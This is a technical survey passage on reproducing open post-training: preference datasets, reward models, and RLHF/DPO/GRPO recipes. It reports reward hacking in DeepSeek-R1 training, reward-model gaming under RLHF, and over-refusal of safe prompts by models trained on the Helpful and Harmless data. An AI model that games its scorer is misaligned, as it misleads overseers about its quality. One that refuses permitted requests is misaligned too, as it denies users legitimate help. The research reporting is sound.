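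Experiments support this, and some off-policy pairs work very well. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) describes a test with a version of Tülu 3 8B that scored 76.0% on a set of school mathematics problems. The training answers in the test came from two weaker models, Llama 3 3B and Llama 3 1B, and none came from Tülu itself. Training Tülu to imitate the 3B model's answers lowered its score to 70.3%, and imitating the 1B model's lowered it to 46.4%. But DPO with the 3B answers as chosen and the 1B answers as rejected raised the score to 81.5%. The difference in quality between the two models' answers produced the improvement, which is the idea behind delta learning.

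The choice of models that generate the answers still matters. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) generated new answers for the prompts of an OLMo 2 preference dataset. The average gain over seven benchmarks was 0.55% with answers from a single pair of models, compared with 1.45% with answers from many pairs. Single pairs also did badly on the model the dataset was designed for, so a poor fit between the dataset and the trained model does not explain the weak result.

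The starting checkpoint can matter even more. Geng and Lambert report a case in which the weaker of two SFT checkpoints was much stronger than the other after DPO. So if a published dataset does not improve a different checkpoint, that does not show the developer's claim was wrong.

An outsider can get around the mismatch by keeping the prompts and replacing everything else. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) did this with the prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The model in training wrote two new answers to each prompt, and the reward model PairRM chose between them. This is a sensible way to train a new assistant, but it is no use for checking an old one because both the answers and the judge have changed.

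### How AI feedback is made

UltraFeedback is the best-known dataset in which a model judged the answers. To build it, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from the small Alpaca 7B to GPT-4 and included ChatGPT and Google's Bard. They also gave the models different principles to follow so that the answers would vary more.

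GPT-4 then rated the four answers to each prompt side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a reason for each rating. Showing it all four at once was meant to make the ratings less random. Separately, it looked at each answer alone, wrote a critique and gave an overall score. Cui and colleagues published the ratings, the critiques and examples of the instructions given to GPT-4, so UltraFeedback preserves more of the judging process than most human-labelled datasets do.

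Much of this detail disappears when developers reduce the scores to pairs for DPO. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random pairs from a widely used version to test which qualities the resulting labels favour. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. A third scorer, which rates only safety, agreed 45.2% of the time, slightly less than chance. The paper infers that the labels favour helpfulness over safety where the two conflict. A simpler explanation may account for much of the result. Safety was not one of the four qualities that GPT-4 rated, and many of the pairs may raise no safety issue. Either way, the labels were not designed to make a model safer.

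Ai2 began Olmo 3's preference data, called Dolci Instruct DPO, by updating the UltraFeedback method. It replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and used newer models to write the answers. The resulting data was no better than the previous Olmo's. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the new models were all so good that the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. They then deliberately made the rejected answers worse. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks for an intermediate 7B version.

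| Preference data used for DPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's preference data | 55.5 |
| Newer answer models, GPT-4.1 as judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | 57.6 |
| Both kinds of pair together | 60.4 |

Differences of about a point may be partly noise, but the gain from combining the two kinds of pair is large enough to take seriously. This gain explains why the final dataset mixes them in roughly equal parts.

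Ai2 still had to correct for length, because judges prefer longer answers and larger models write them. In a fifth of the unfiltered GPT-judged pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ai2 filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs to keep the difference within 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores, but the team preferred the shorter replies in its informal tests. Ai2 also removed chosen answers in which a model identified itself as another developer's model. Geng and Lambert list assistants that introduce themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen among the problems they encountered.

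### When the judge is no longer available

One half of the Dolci data can be rebuilt, because anyone can download Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, generate new answers and label them by the same rule, though the wording of the answers will vary. Labels that a program can decide, for example by checking which of two answers to a mathematics problem is correct, can also be reproduced. The other half of the Dolci data depends on GPT-4.1, which runs only on servers that OpenAI controls, so it can be rebuilt only while OpenAI offers that model.

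Once a company retires a closed model that was used to label a dataset, the old labels remain but nobody outside the company can produce more of them. Researchers can no longer get its label for a new answer, submit the same pair ten times to see how often the verdict changes, or reword one instruction to see which labels flip. A newer model under the same name is not a substitute, because it may label the same pairs differently.

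The loss already limits research. *How Language Models Learn Taste* found that DPO moved Tülu 3's brand choices towards GPT-4o's by 8 points, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14. Only a later version of GPT-4o was available for the comparison, so the original judge's influence could have been larger or smaller.

UltraFeedback may also be biased, because GPT-4 was both one of the competing models and the judge, and Wang and colleagues note that it tends to prefer its own answers. A researcher can rescore the public rows with a different judge and look for signs that GPT-4 favored itself. Testing whether better instructions would have removed any such bias would require the 2023 version of GPT-4.

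Developers can avoid most of this by using an open-weight judge and naming the exact version, since anyone can keep a copy of the weights. This also avoids the terms some companies place on training with their models' outputs. But the best open-weight judge may be weaker than the best closed one.

### What outsiders found by reading the rows

Reading a preference dataset can be the most useful way to check it. Argilla, which makes data annotation software, was preparing to train an assistant called Notus 7B on UltraFeedback. Its staff sorted the rows by the chosen answer's score and read those at the top. Some answers with the maximum overall score of 10 were plainly bad, and GPT-4's written critiques of them were very negative. Argilla found hundreds of these cases, reported the error and later narrowed the suspect cases down to about 2,000.

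The data for Zephyr 7B, a popular open assistant, had used the overall scores to decide which answers counted as chosen. For Notus, Argilla instead used the average of the four separate ratings, which changed the chosen answer in about half of all cases. The scoring error can explain only a small part of that change, because its 2,000 cases would affect at most about 3% of the prompts. The rest comes from using GPT-4's ratings instead of its overall scores. Developers can therefore build quite different datasets from the same GPT-4 judgments of the same answers, depending on which number they use.

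The error barely showed in benchmark scores. Argilla trained Notus with Zephyr's recipe and changed only the preference data. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. On AlpacaEval, which counts how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model, Notus scored 91.4% and Zephyr 90.6%. Argilla caught the error because UltraFeedback's rows held the critique next to the score. If the rows had held only chosen and rejected answers, the bad ones would have looked like ordinary noise.

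Because UltraFeedback's prompts are public, researchers at Ai2 were able to find a second fault. The dataset includes prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark for truthful answers, so the TruthfulQA scores of Notus and Zephyr are unreliable. Goodfire now offers a public tool that searches preference rows for differences that DPO is likely to amplify, which may help others find problems before training.

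A larger audit, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), examined the human judgements in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Anthropic published the dataset in 2022, and it has helped train more than 200 models. According to the paper, crowdworkers produced the helpful part, about 73% of the data, by asking a model for assistance and picking the better of two replies. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of the two. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm.

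The auditors read 400 conversations from the harmless part to work out categories, then classified a random tenth of that part, about 4,200 conversations. They looked only at the answers that crowdworkers had preferred. Of these, 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful answers chosen over worse ones. Only one team member classified each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but acceptable answers would be in the minority even if the error were large.

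How much this matters depends on how a developer uses the data. Lambert points out that a chosen answer only has to be better than its alternative, and that a model can learn from the contrast even if both are bad. But a common recipe, which the auditors also followed, trains the model to imitate the chosen answers before applying DPO, and this teaches it the harmful answers directly.

To see what models learn from the dataset, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on different portions of it. They chose old models because newer ones might have had extensive safety training that could confuse the results. After training on the helpful part alone, GPT-2 refused about 0.1% of both the safe and the unsafe prompts in a test called XSTest. After training on the whole dataset, it refused 61% of the unsafe prompts and 34% of the safe ones. Some of these refusals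 were probably failures to understand, because the auditors counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, and the models had also learned to apologise when they didn't understand the question, much as the chosen answers did.

Refusal rates varied with the group a prompt mentioned. The fully trained GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% that mentioned Hispanic people, but 30% that mentioned "young" and 20% that mentioned "older". The words "young" and "old" are more common in the helpful part of the dataset, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmless part. Chehbouni and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to link some groups with harm.

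They tested this by removing every row whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms and training again. Refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia, from 16% to 17%. The result supports the suspicion but doesn't settle it, because all three models also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so the filtering may have reduced refusals in general. An outsider with only the trained weights could have measured the unequal refusals, but could not have counted the terms, removed the rows or run the comparison.

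The public rows have no severity labels, even though the harmless section includes both a question about what someone would write in alphabet soup and prompts about violent crime. Nobody can now recover how serious each crowdworker thought a request was, and a model trained on the pairs gives both kinds of row the same weight.

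## Reward models: whether a published scorer can be retrained

A developer that uses RLHF trains a reward model on its preference pairs before training the assistant. An outsider with the same pairs and starting model can usually train a reward model that does about as well on tests. But the copy will score many answers differently from the original, and an assistant trained with it may learn different behaviors.

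### From pairs to a score

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. The developer replaces the final layer, which predicts the next token, with a small layer that outputs one number. That number, written r, is the model's score for an answer to a given prompt.

Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, derives the training rule from the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Every item has a positive strength, and the probability that one item beats another is its strength divided by the sum of both. If an answer's strength is e^r, dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by the strength of the chosen answer gives:

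P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen))) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen answer scores 2.5 and the rejected one 1.5, the gap is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the judge picked the chosen answer, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the prediction would be 27% and the loss 1.31, and the pair would change the weights much more. With a gap of 3, the prediction is already 95%, so the pair changes the weights very little.

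The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score does not affect the result. Two equally good reward models can therefore give the same answer very different scores. Anyone checking a retrained model has to compare rankings or score differences, not raw scores.

Some newer reward models write out a judgement instead. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one that NVIDIA built from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The reward model compares two answers in writing, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. NVIDIA trained it by reinforcement learning because several studies had found that such models generalise better and are harder to exploit. Rebuilding one therefore requires reinforcement learning software and the exact reward formula, as well as the preference pairs.

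### What comes with a public reward model

To retrain a reward model, an outsider needs the starting model, the preference pairs, the rules for filtering them, the training settings and the seed. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) supply most of this in *Skywork-Reward* for two reward models from the Chinese company Skywork AI. They published the weights and about 80,000 pairs, all from public sources. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 27B for two passes through the data, and they list the batch size, optimiser and learning rates. They do not list the seed, so a retrained copy would start with different random numbers in its new final layer.

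Their filtering is harder to repeat. They cut the data down from 378,000 pairs, most of them synthetic conversations that an older reward model had scored. The older model often rated answers from a small Llama model above those from larger ones, so they subtracted 0.1 from the scores of the small model's answers, without checking whether another figure would work better. For the safety data, they kept only the adversarial pairs that an earlier version of their own reward model got right. An outsider can train on the filtered pairs, but would need that earlier version to repeat the safety filtering.

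Substituting another public dataset produces a different scorer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models by the preference data they were trained on. The model trained on 100,000 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots, scored 69.4 at predicting human preferences, compared with 64.4 for the model trained on UltraFeedback. On RewardBench 2, which mostly tests for correct answers, the Chatbot Arena model scored 52.2 and the UltraFeedback model 64.7.

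Public reward models fall into three groups by what is released with them. Models in the first group come with only their weights, so outsiders can use them to score any answer but cannot retrain them. It can be hard to tell which models belong in this group, because the training pairs may be public under another name. NVIDIA's reward model for Nemotron 3 Super belonged at least partly to this group when it came out in March 2026. Its card, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces as *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), named the starting model but referred readers to a technical report "coming soon" for the training details.

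Skywork-Reward has both its weights and data published, and researchers were still using both in 2026. NVIDIA's reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano is a more recent but less complete example. NVIDIA trained it on HelpSteer3, the "commercially-friendly" part of a set of 140,000 Arena preferences, and a synthetic safety blend. Anyone retraining it would need to know which Arena rows NVIDIA kept. The safety blend probably matters more, since NVIDIA had removed potentially unsafe prompts from HelpSteer3.

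The fullest releases also include code. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) comes with its reward models, training code and analysis code. Training used public preference pairs and fixed random seeds. The models were built for research and have two or three billion parameters, and no developer used them to align a product.

Among the main open-weight developers, only NVIDIA publishes the reward models it used on its own assistants. FriendliAI hosts NVIDIA's cards for Nemotron 3 Nano and Super, as well as the June card for Ultra (FriendliAI, 2026). All three models allow commercial use. The releases of DeepSeek R1, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 include no known reward model. Even NVIDIA's release is hard to rebuild, because the reward model for Nano is nearly eight times the size of Nano. A university group that could afford to post-train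 Nano might therefore be unable to retrain its reward model.

### How much retrained scorers differ

In a Google study, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained an older language model, T5, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then trained five reward models from each copy, again with different seeds, which gave 25 for each task and size. On new pairs similar to the training data, the 25 performed almost identically. At the largest size, three billion parameters, their accuracy on a chatbot task averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

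The scorers differed far more when choosing among fresh answers. Given 16 answers to the same prompt, two scorers from different pretraining runs picked different winners more than half the time. Scorers that shared a pretraining run agreed more often. RLHF then widened the disagreement, because it moved the assistant towards answers that its own scorer overrated. Matching the original's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a rebuild has recovered the same scorer. Using the same starting checkpoint helps more than using the same fine-tuning seed.

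Eisenstein and colleagues also tried combining five scorers on a summarization task. Summaries chosen by the average score of five scorers from different pretraining runs beat the untuned model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the five shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a typical single scorer.

T5 is small and old, but later work supports the same conclusion. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share one frozen copy of Gemma 2B and differ only in their final layers. They trained on the same pairs, yet the variance of their scores for the same answer averaged more than 4. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2, twice the score gap that corresponds to 73% confidence. Some of this variance may be harmless, since adding a constant to all of one model's scores would increase it without changing any ranking.

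Someone who retrains a reward model and checks only its average benchmark score could miss a large change in one category. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), overall scores on RewardBench 2 varied by about 0.011 across five seeds, but scores in one category, which depends on subtle differences between answers, varied by 0.072.

Even the original weights do not always give the same result twice. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* begins with a user who tested one public reward model three times, changing only how many answers the computer processed at once. The model agreed with the labels 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% of the time. Correcting the user's faulty conversation formatting and making two other small changes to how the software prepared the text narrowed the range to 45.2–46.1%. The post concludes that 1–3% error is unavoidable on most results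 of this kind.

### Values that come from the starting model

Unlike the seed, which produces scattered differences, the choice of starting model can shift scores in a consistent direction. Christian and colleagues tested ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They used 54 short prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and ranked possible one-word answers by score. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, the ten top-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five about relationships and none about achievement, compared with 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement for a Llama-based model.

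Because those ten models also differed in their training data, the team trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same pairs with the same settings. On the Skywork data, the gap narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then persisted. Experiments with a second dataset suggested that bringing the two models close together takes about 100,000 pairs or more. In a smaller test with a Qwen model, even that many pairs were not enough. The same difference was present in the word probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models before any preference training.

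One-word answers are a narrow test, and it is unclear how much the difference would affect an assistant's ordinary replies. The result still matters for rebuilding, because if a developer publishes its preference pairs without naming the starting model, two careful outsiders could train on the same data and get scorers that reward different things. None of the ten public models came from Meta or Google, so the study does not show what either company rewarded when it aligned its own assistants.

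### The Skywork-Reward overlap

RewardBench, which Ai2 introduced in 2024, became the standard test of reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and measures how often a model scores the better answer higher. In October 2024, the larger Skywork-Reward model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard.

The RewardBench team then told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in their training data might overlap with the test. Most came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by Llama 3.1 405B. The team suspected that Llama had been trained on the test prompts and was reproducing them. A script that looks for shared runs of seven or more words found 5,402 prompts in the Skywork data that matched 673 test prompts, more than a fifth of the test set.

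Liu and colleagues removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs, which cut the matches to 445, and retrained both models on the remaining 77,000 or so pairs.

| Model | Original score | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | 93.8 | 94.3 |

If the overlap had inflated the original scores, removing it should have lowered them. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs may have favoured answers that RewardBench counts as worse. But the gains are no larger than the variation between seeds in other studies, so they are not good evidence that the removal helped. It is safer to conclude that the overlap did not noticeably raise the total score.

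Because the pairs were published, people outside Skywork AI could count the matches and test whether they mattered, which the weights alone would not have allowed. The same script found 15,349 matching prompts in Preference 700K, another public collection used to train several leading reward models. Skywork AI had also trained versions that scored up to 96.8 but withheld them, partly because it could not tell whether the higher scores reflected better rewards or overfitting to the test.

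### Whether a high score means a useful reward model

That doubt was reasonable, because *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results in RLHF. Ai2 responded with a harder test, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,865 prompts, mostly previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

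Malik and colleagues then checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models work in practice. They first had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks. The models' performance on this task had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, so RewardBench 2 is a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best answer.

It was a poor guide for RLHF. Tülu 3 8B was trained from its SFT checkpoint with 17 different reward models, and each run's scores on nine tasks were averaged. The SFT checkpoint's average was 54.1. The table shows five of the runs.

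| Reward model's starting point | Its training pairs | RewardBench 2 score | Assistant's score after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, deliberately corrupted | 6.1 | 38.0 |

A very bad reward model ruined the assistant, but above a fairly low benchmark score, further gains made almost no difference. The highest-scoring reward model barely improved the assistant. Malik and colleagues think this is because it started from a different model than the assistant did, though both starting models came from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in post-training. Reward models trained only on Skywork pairs, whose prompts differ from those in the RLHF run, also did worse. These results come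 from one assistant, so the size of the effect could differ for others.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) also found that the version of a judge that was most accurate on fixed tests was not always the best one to train against. Results depended on the length of the training run too. With one specially trained judge, the assistant's rating peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of an assistant trained with the off-the-shelf version of the same judge.

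Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished weights. The preference pairs and code are therefore more useful than the weights to someone building a new assistant. An auditor who wants to know what a developer rewarded, however, needs the developer's own scorer.

### The case for publishing reward models first

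Even if a developer withholds everything else, the main reason to publish a reward model is to let outsiders audit it. They can add flattery, a refusal or a false claim to an answer and see whether its score goes up. These tests show which answers earned a high score, whereas a written policy describes how the company wants its assistant to behave.

The preference pairs alone may not reveal a reward model's quirks. In the pairs that Eisenstein and colleagues used for their chatbot task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After RLHF with three of the five reward models, roughly half of the assistant's answers contained them. Reading the data would have given little warning of this, but scoring the same answer with and without a list might have. A scorer retrained from the published pairs can't fully replace the original, because it may have different quirks.

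A published reward model can still leave out part of the reward used in training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which documents another NVIDIA model, describes adjusting the reward model's scores for length and adding a bonus for good, concise answers. An outsider with only the reward model would miss that pressure towards short replies. Assistants trained with DPO have no separate reward model to publish, but anyone with the checkpoints from before and after DPO can calculate the implicit reward from the two checkpoints' probabilities. Liu and colleagues note that these implicit rewards are generally less accurate than those from a dedicated reward model.

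The main objection to publishing a scorer is that people can search for text that scores well without being good, much as website owners write for search engines. Developers also use reward models to choose training data, so such text could end up in the training data of a future model. A competitor might also train an assistant too heavily on the scorer's ratings and release a worse product as a result.

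Developers who publish the scorer used in training can keep a second one private to test for gaming. This works only if the two have different weaknesses. When Eisenstein and colleagues tested their assistants with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, they found less gaming than when they used PaLM 2, which had not been trained on that data. A private scorer trained on the public pairs could therefore fail to detect gaming.

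Keeping a scorer secret also does little to prevent the most common form of gaming, because RLHF itself pushes the assistant towards whatever the scorer overrates. The risk from outsiders is greatest while a developer is still using the scorer to train models or select data. The developer could remove most of that risk by publishing the scorer only after retiring it, and auditors could still examine what the finished assistant had been rewarded for.

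## Training recipes: from a paper and its code to the same result

An outsider who has the preference pairs, and a reward model if the method needs one, still has to train the assistant. The formulas for RLHF and DPO are short and public, but much of the result depends on settings and software that papers often leave out.

### The RLHF and DPO formulas

RLHF looks for the model whose answers earn the highest average value of:

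R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × KL(π(y|x) ‖ π_SFT(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. π is the model being trained and π_SFT is the SFT checkpoint it started from, so π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained writes y in reply to x. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. For a single answer, software usually estimates it as log(π(y|x) ÷ π_SFT(y|x)). The constant β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. If β is 0.05 and the model being trained is 1,000 times likelier than the SFT checkpoint to write an answer, the penalty is 0.05 × 6.9 (the natural log of 1,000), or about 0.35 points of reward.

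DPO needs no reward model and makes this loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_c|x) ÷ π_SFT(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x) ÷ π_SFT(y_r|x)))

The chosen answer is y_c, the rejected one is y_r, and σ is the sigmoid function from the reward model's loss. At the start of training π and π_SFT are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.659 with β at 0.05 and to 0.405 with β at 0.5. Two teams that use the same formula and the same pairs can therefore train quite different models if one of them has to guess β.

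The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, matters as much. Lambert recalls in the launch post for *Tülu 3* that for months after the DPO paper came out in May 2023, nobody trained a clearly influential model with it. The breakthrough came with Zephyr, Tülu 2 and a few other models, which all depended on a lower learning rate.

### Rebuilding OpenAI's summarizer

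In the founding case of an RLHF rebuild, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues set out to reproduce the 2020 summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI. Stiennon's team had published their data, reference code and a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Summarization was a more practical target than a general assistant such as InstructGPT because summaries are short and their faults are easy to spot.

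The team started from Pythia base models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It trained each one on 116,722 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, then trained a reward model on 92,858 human comparisons. The last stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. The team used four random seeds and a single learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI searched for a good rate at each stage.

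Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details. OpenAI had stated some of them in its paper, but the team had to find others in the code or infer them. For example, OpenAI reported a million training episodes, though the dataset has only 116,722 posts. Huang and colleagues made an "educated guess" that OpenAI had reshuffled the posts and gone through them about 8.6 times.

Training software processes texts in batches and fills the shorter ones to equal length with a padding token, which the loss ignores. To save a step, many programmers use the end-of-text token, which closes every summary, as padding. The loss then ignores the real endings too, and the model never learns to stop writing. A summary without an ending also has no valid score, because the reward model learns to give its score at the end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token and gave unfinished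 summaries a fixed score of −1, as they suspect OpenAI did.

Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, distorts a ratio that PPO uses in its updates. The ratio is each token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. Before the first update it should be exactly 1, because the weights have not changed. With dropout on, two passes through the same weights switch off different parts and might give a token probabilities of 0.50 and then 0.65, a ratio of 1.3. PPO usually stops reinforcing a good token once its probability has risen by more than 20%, so this token would be left out even though training had not yet changed its probability. Dropout adds the same kind of error to the KL penalty. The team turned it off at every stage.

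The reward model's new final layer starts from small random numbers, and OpenAI's paper and code seem to differ on how widely these are spread. The paper gives their distribution as N(0, 1/(d + 1)), a bell curve centred on zero, where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The code uses 1/√(d + 1) instead of 1/(d + 1). Huang and colleagues call the paper's version a typo and follow the code. But the two may agree, because the second number in this notation is usually the variance, while software takes its square root, the standard deviation. A rebuilder who enters the paper's figure as a standard deviation gets starting values about 45 times too small when d is 2,048. Training may correct much of that, but without the code nobody could tell which reading OpenAI intended.

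The rebuild supported OpenAI's main conclusion that larger models do better. The reward models matched held-out human judgements 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of the time, from smallest to largest. GPT-3.5, as judge, chose the best 6.9B model's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8B and 6.9B models both beat OpenAI's 1.3B model.

That successfully reproduces the research conclusion. It is weaker evidence that the models behave similarly, because both winning models are more than twice the size of OpenAI's and started from different base models. The judge was also an AI that may favour long summaries, although the PPO models still beat the SFT models when the team compared summaries of similar length.

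Two of the 1B runs went wrong. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, which at β = 0.05 subtracts 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward. The reward model's scores rose by more than that, so these runs scored higher than the others under the formula. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time, and some consisted of words run together without spaces. Someone rebuilding the work with only one of those seeds might have blamed the recipe.

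### Summing or averaging the loss

Many newer recipes replace PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 answers are right, training makes those 4 more likely and the other 12 less likely. The software then combines the losses for every token in every answer into a single number, which it can do in several ways.

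Take a batch with one answer of 10 tokens and one of 100, and assume that every token has a similar loss.

| How the software combines losses | Weight of each token in the short answer | Weight of each token in the long answer | Short answer's share | Long answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average within each answer, then across answers | 1/20 | 1/200 | 50% | 50% |
| Average over all tokens in the batch | 1/110 | 1/110 | 9% | 91% |
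| Sum within each answer, then average across answers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 9% | 91% |

GRPO's original formula averages the loss within each answer first, then across answers. If two answers are wrong and one is ten times as long as the other, each token of the longer one receives a tenth of the correction. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that this averaging penalizes repetitive or nonsensical long answers too little, and that answers grow longer as a result. The model also learns less from each token of a good long answer. *DAPO* therefore averages over the tokens of all answers together.

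Summing gives the same shares as the overall average in this batch, but the total is 55 times larger. Common optimizers rescale their updates, which would largely cancel a constant factor, but this one changes with the length of the answers. If the next batch held two answers of 100 tokens each, every token would weigh 1/200 under the overall average and still 1/2 under the sum, a factor of 100.

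A paper that says only "we used GRPO" does not specify this choice, and the software's default may not match the published formula. verl, a popular open-source reinforcement learning library, supports all three methods and averages over all tokens by default, according to its documentation page *Recipe* (2025). Someone who runs GRPO in verl with the default setting therefore gets the method in the second row of the table, while the original formula is in the first.

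### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025 without the training data or code. In May, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, noted that the training settings were missing too. A later version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), supplied many of them. For R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, for 10,400 steps. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and performance jumped.

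The paper also describes the part of training closest to alignment. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs judged by its own DeepSeek-V3, and a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The final reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400. Training longer with these rewards risked reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in the scorer. In one experiment, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. Someone who had every dataset but didn't know to limit these rewards to 400 steps could well have run into this problem.

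Open R1 (2025), a Hugging Face project, planned to rebuild the whole training process of DeepSeek's R1 in three steps. The first was to reproduce one of the small models DeepSeek had made by training existing models on R1's answers. The second was to repeat the pure reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and the third was to go from a base model to a finished assistant in several stages of training. The project announced in May 2025 that it had completed the first step, and its news page lists no later milestone.

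For that step, Open R1 trained a 7B Qwen model on 350,000 checked solutions written by R1. The model card, *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, says the result replicates the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's own 7B model. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports independent scores for an Open R1 model but doesn't specify which version. That model scored 48.3% on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, against 52.3% for DeepSeek's model. On the 2025 AIME, the scores were 35.5% and 39.0%. These are close, but the training relied on R1's answers, so the result shows that outsiders can copy from the finished model, not that they can produce such a model themselves.

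DAPO addressed the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had also applied its R1-Zero method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model, and reported 47% on AIME 2024. DAPO's first attempt with plain GRPO on the same base model reached 30%. The paper then added five techniques one after another.

| Recipe, each row adding to the one above | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36 |
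| Let probabilities rise further in each update | 38 |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Average the loss over all tokens | 42 |
| Replace prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50 |

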